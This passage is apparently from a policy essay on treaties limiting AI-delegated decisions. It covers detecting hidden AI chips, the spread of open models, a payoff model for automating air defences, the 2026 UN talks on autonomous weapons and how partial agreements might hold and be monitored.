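That level may fall, because better methods let developers train the same model with fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this would affect three enforcement tasks: controlling chips in monitored sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical first, while the other two tasks remain manageable because inspectors can follow each chip from one of a few factories.

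A site's size is measured here by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would match its computing power. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and with 100, the site fits in a 12-metre container.

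Sales records help to track AI chips, but they are not enough. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located data centres that hold only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. They would not rule out a government hiding a site with as many as 100,000 chips.

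The number of possible holdouts rises quickly as projects need fewer chips. MIRI estimates that 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a project that needs 10,000 chips costs roughly $300 million, which limits it to governments and large companies. A project that needs 100 costs about $3 million, which many universities and criminal groups could afford. If the number of chips needed halved every year, it would fall from 10,000 to 100 in between six and seven years.

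MIRI's draft would require members to place any group of more than 16 chips in a monitored site. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times larger. Inspectors, whistleblowers and truthful AI systems could cover much of the gap inside member countries, but a country that hasn't signed has agreed to none of these checks. Assuming truthful detection therefore helps least with hidden computers outside the agreement, because their owners don't have to run honest AI systems or let anyone else question the ones they run.

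### Delegation on ordinary computers

Controls on chips, such as export controls, would do little to stop a holdout from delegating to AI that already exists. A bank that wants software to decide its loans can download one of many capable models that companies have released openly, and nobody can recall the copies. If the model needs two seconds on one chip to assess an application, that chip can assess more than 15 million a year. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, but many delegated decisions could run on them.

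MIRI doesn't try to prevent this. Its thresholds deliberately exclude most household use, and its draft explicitly permits applications such as industrial automation. The coalition might still help a restraint agreement indirectly. If it stopped AI from improving, the advantage of delegating would stop growing too, and a promise that was shallow when states made it would be more likely to stay shallow.

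Holdouts are also less dangerous to an agreement on delegation in one respect, because a state that automates its air defences mainly threatens its neighbours. Two rivals on a narrow sea therefore need signatures only from the countries that could attack them.

The original air-defence payoffs show how large an outside threat a member can tolerate. Suppose a state has two rivals, one that has signed and would automate immediately if the state did, and one that never signed and has already automated. Let w be the share of the state's security that depends on the rival that signed. Keeping the promise is worth 2.5w + 0.6(1 − w), and automating is worth 1.0, so the state does better by keeping its promise if w is more than about 21%. If slow officers left the state so exposed to the holdout that the 0.6 fell to −1, w would have to be more than about 57%.

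An agreement could reduce this pressure by letting members automate the missile batteries that face a holdout. Truthful AI systems could report which batteries were automated and whether they had moved. But a government that had built and tested the software for one border could quickly install it on another, so the exception would leave everyone less time to respond.

For commercial decisions, the best protection against relocation is to apply the rule wherever the customer lives. The EU's AI Act already covers some foreign companies if people in the EU use what their systems produce. Under a similar rule, a foreign lender could sell loans in the agreement's member countries only if it let truthful AI systems report on its decisions or came from a country that the members had certified. The lender could still delegate its decisions to AI elsewhere.

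### The talks on autonomous weapons

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The negotiations take place under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule.

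The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Its chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States preferred five years of talks on a non-binding agreement, and Britain, France and Germany wanted to leave the legal status open, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how treaty supporters weakened their text during the last night of the conference to keep both countries on board. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three they were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate"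 a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

China's position is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists China among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. This second-hand account is weak evidence of what China would sign. China's earlier proposals would have banned only weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped once launched. Few armies want such weapons, so a ban limited to them would restrict very little.

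The forum needs everyone's consent and got it by asking for almost nothing, which fits Barrett's prediction. Løvold concludes that governments that want real limits will have to pursue them elsewhere, which would mean a deeper treaty without the main military powers.

Other governments banned landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 through separate treaties that the United States, Russia and China didn't join. The landmine treaty gained more than 160 members, and for many years it seemed to discourage mine use even by some countries outside it. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave because of the threat from Russia. Russia had never signed, so they weren't responding to a violation. In terms of the calculation above, almost none of the five countries' security depended on rivals that had signed.

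A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put the same countries in the same position, and the military advantage at stake might be much larger. The treaty could still hold among states whose likely opponents had also joined. An agreement between the United States and China would be different, because each is the other's main rival in military AI. They could keep to it even if Russia stayed out, as long as neither came to see Russia's automated weapons as the greater danger.

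### When a partial agreement holds

An agreement is likely to hold without some signatures if each member would still rather keep its promise even when outsiders delegate as much as they like. For weapons, this usually means that the members' most dangerous rivals have joined. For commerce, it means that outsiders can't use cheaper delegated decisions to win customers in member countries. Each member must also have enough to lose by leaving, either because the others would then abandon restraint or because they would close their markets to it.

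The members could also offer something to governments that won't sign. The Montreal Protocol let its members trade with a non-member as if it had joined, provided the non-member's data showed it was meeting the limits. A government that dislikes treaties could similarly let truthful AI systems report on its air defences. Its neighbours would then know whether they had anything to fear, which could be enough in an assurance game for them to keep their own promises.

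Monitors should count the decisions that people still make across the whole market or region, including those of non-members. They could not tell from compliance records that such an agreement was failing, because every member might comply until the day it left. If compliant banks kept perfect records while their share of lending fell from 90% to 60%, the rule would be moving lending decisions abroad.

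In military agreements, the warning signs would probably appear first near the holdouts. Researchers could compare members that border an automated rival with members that don't. If the first group spent much more on standby networks, asked for more exemptions or began to discuss withdrawal, the likely cause would be fear of being overtaken. Another bad sign would be if new members came only from countries with no automated weapons to give up, because the agreement would be growing without restraining anyone.
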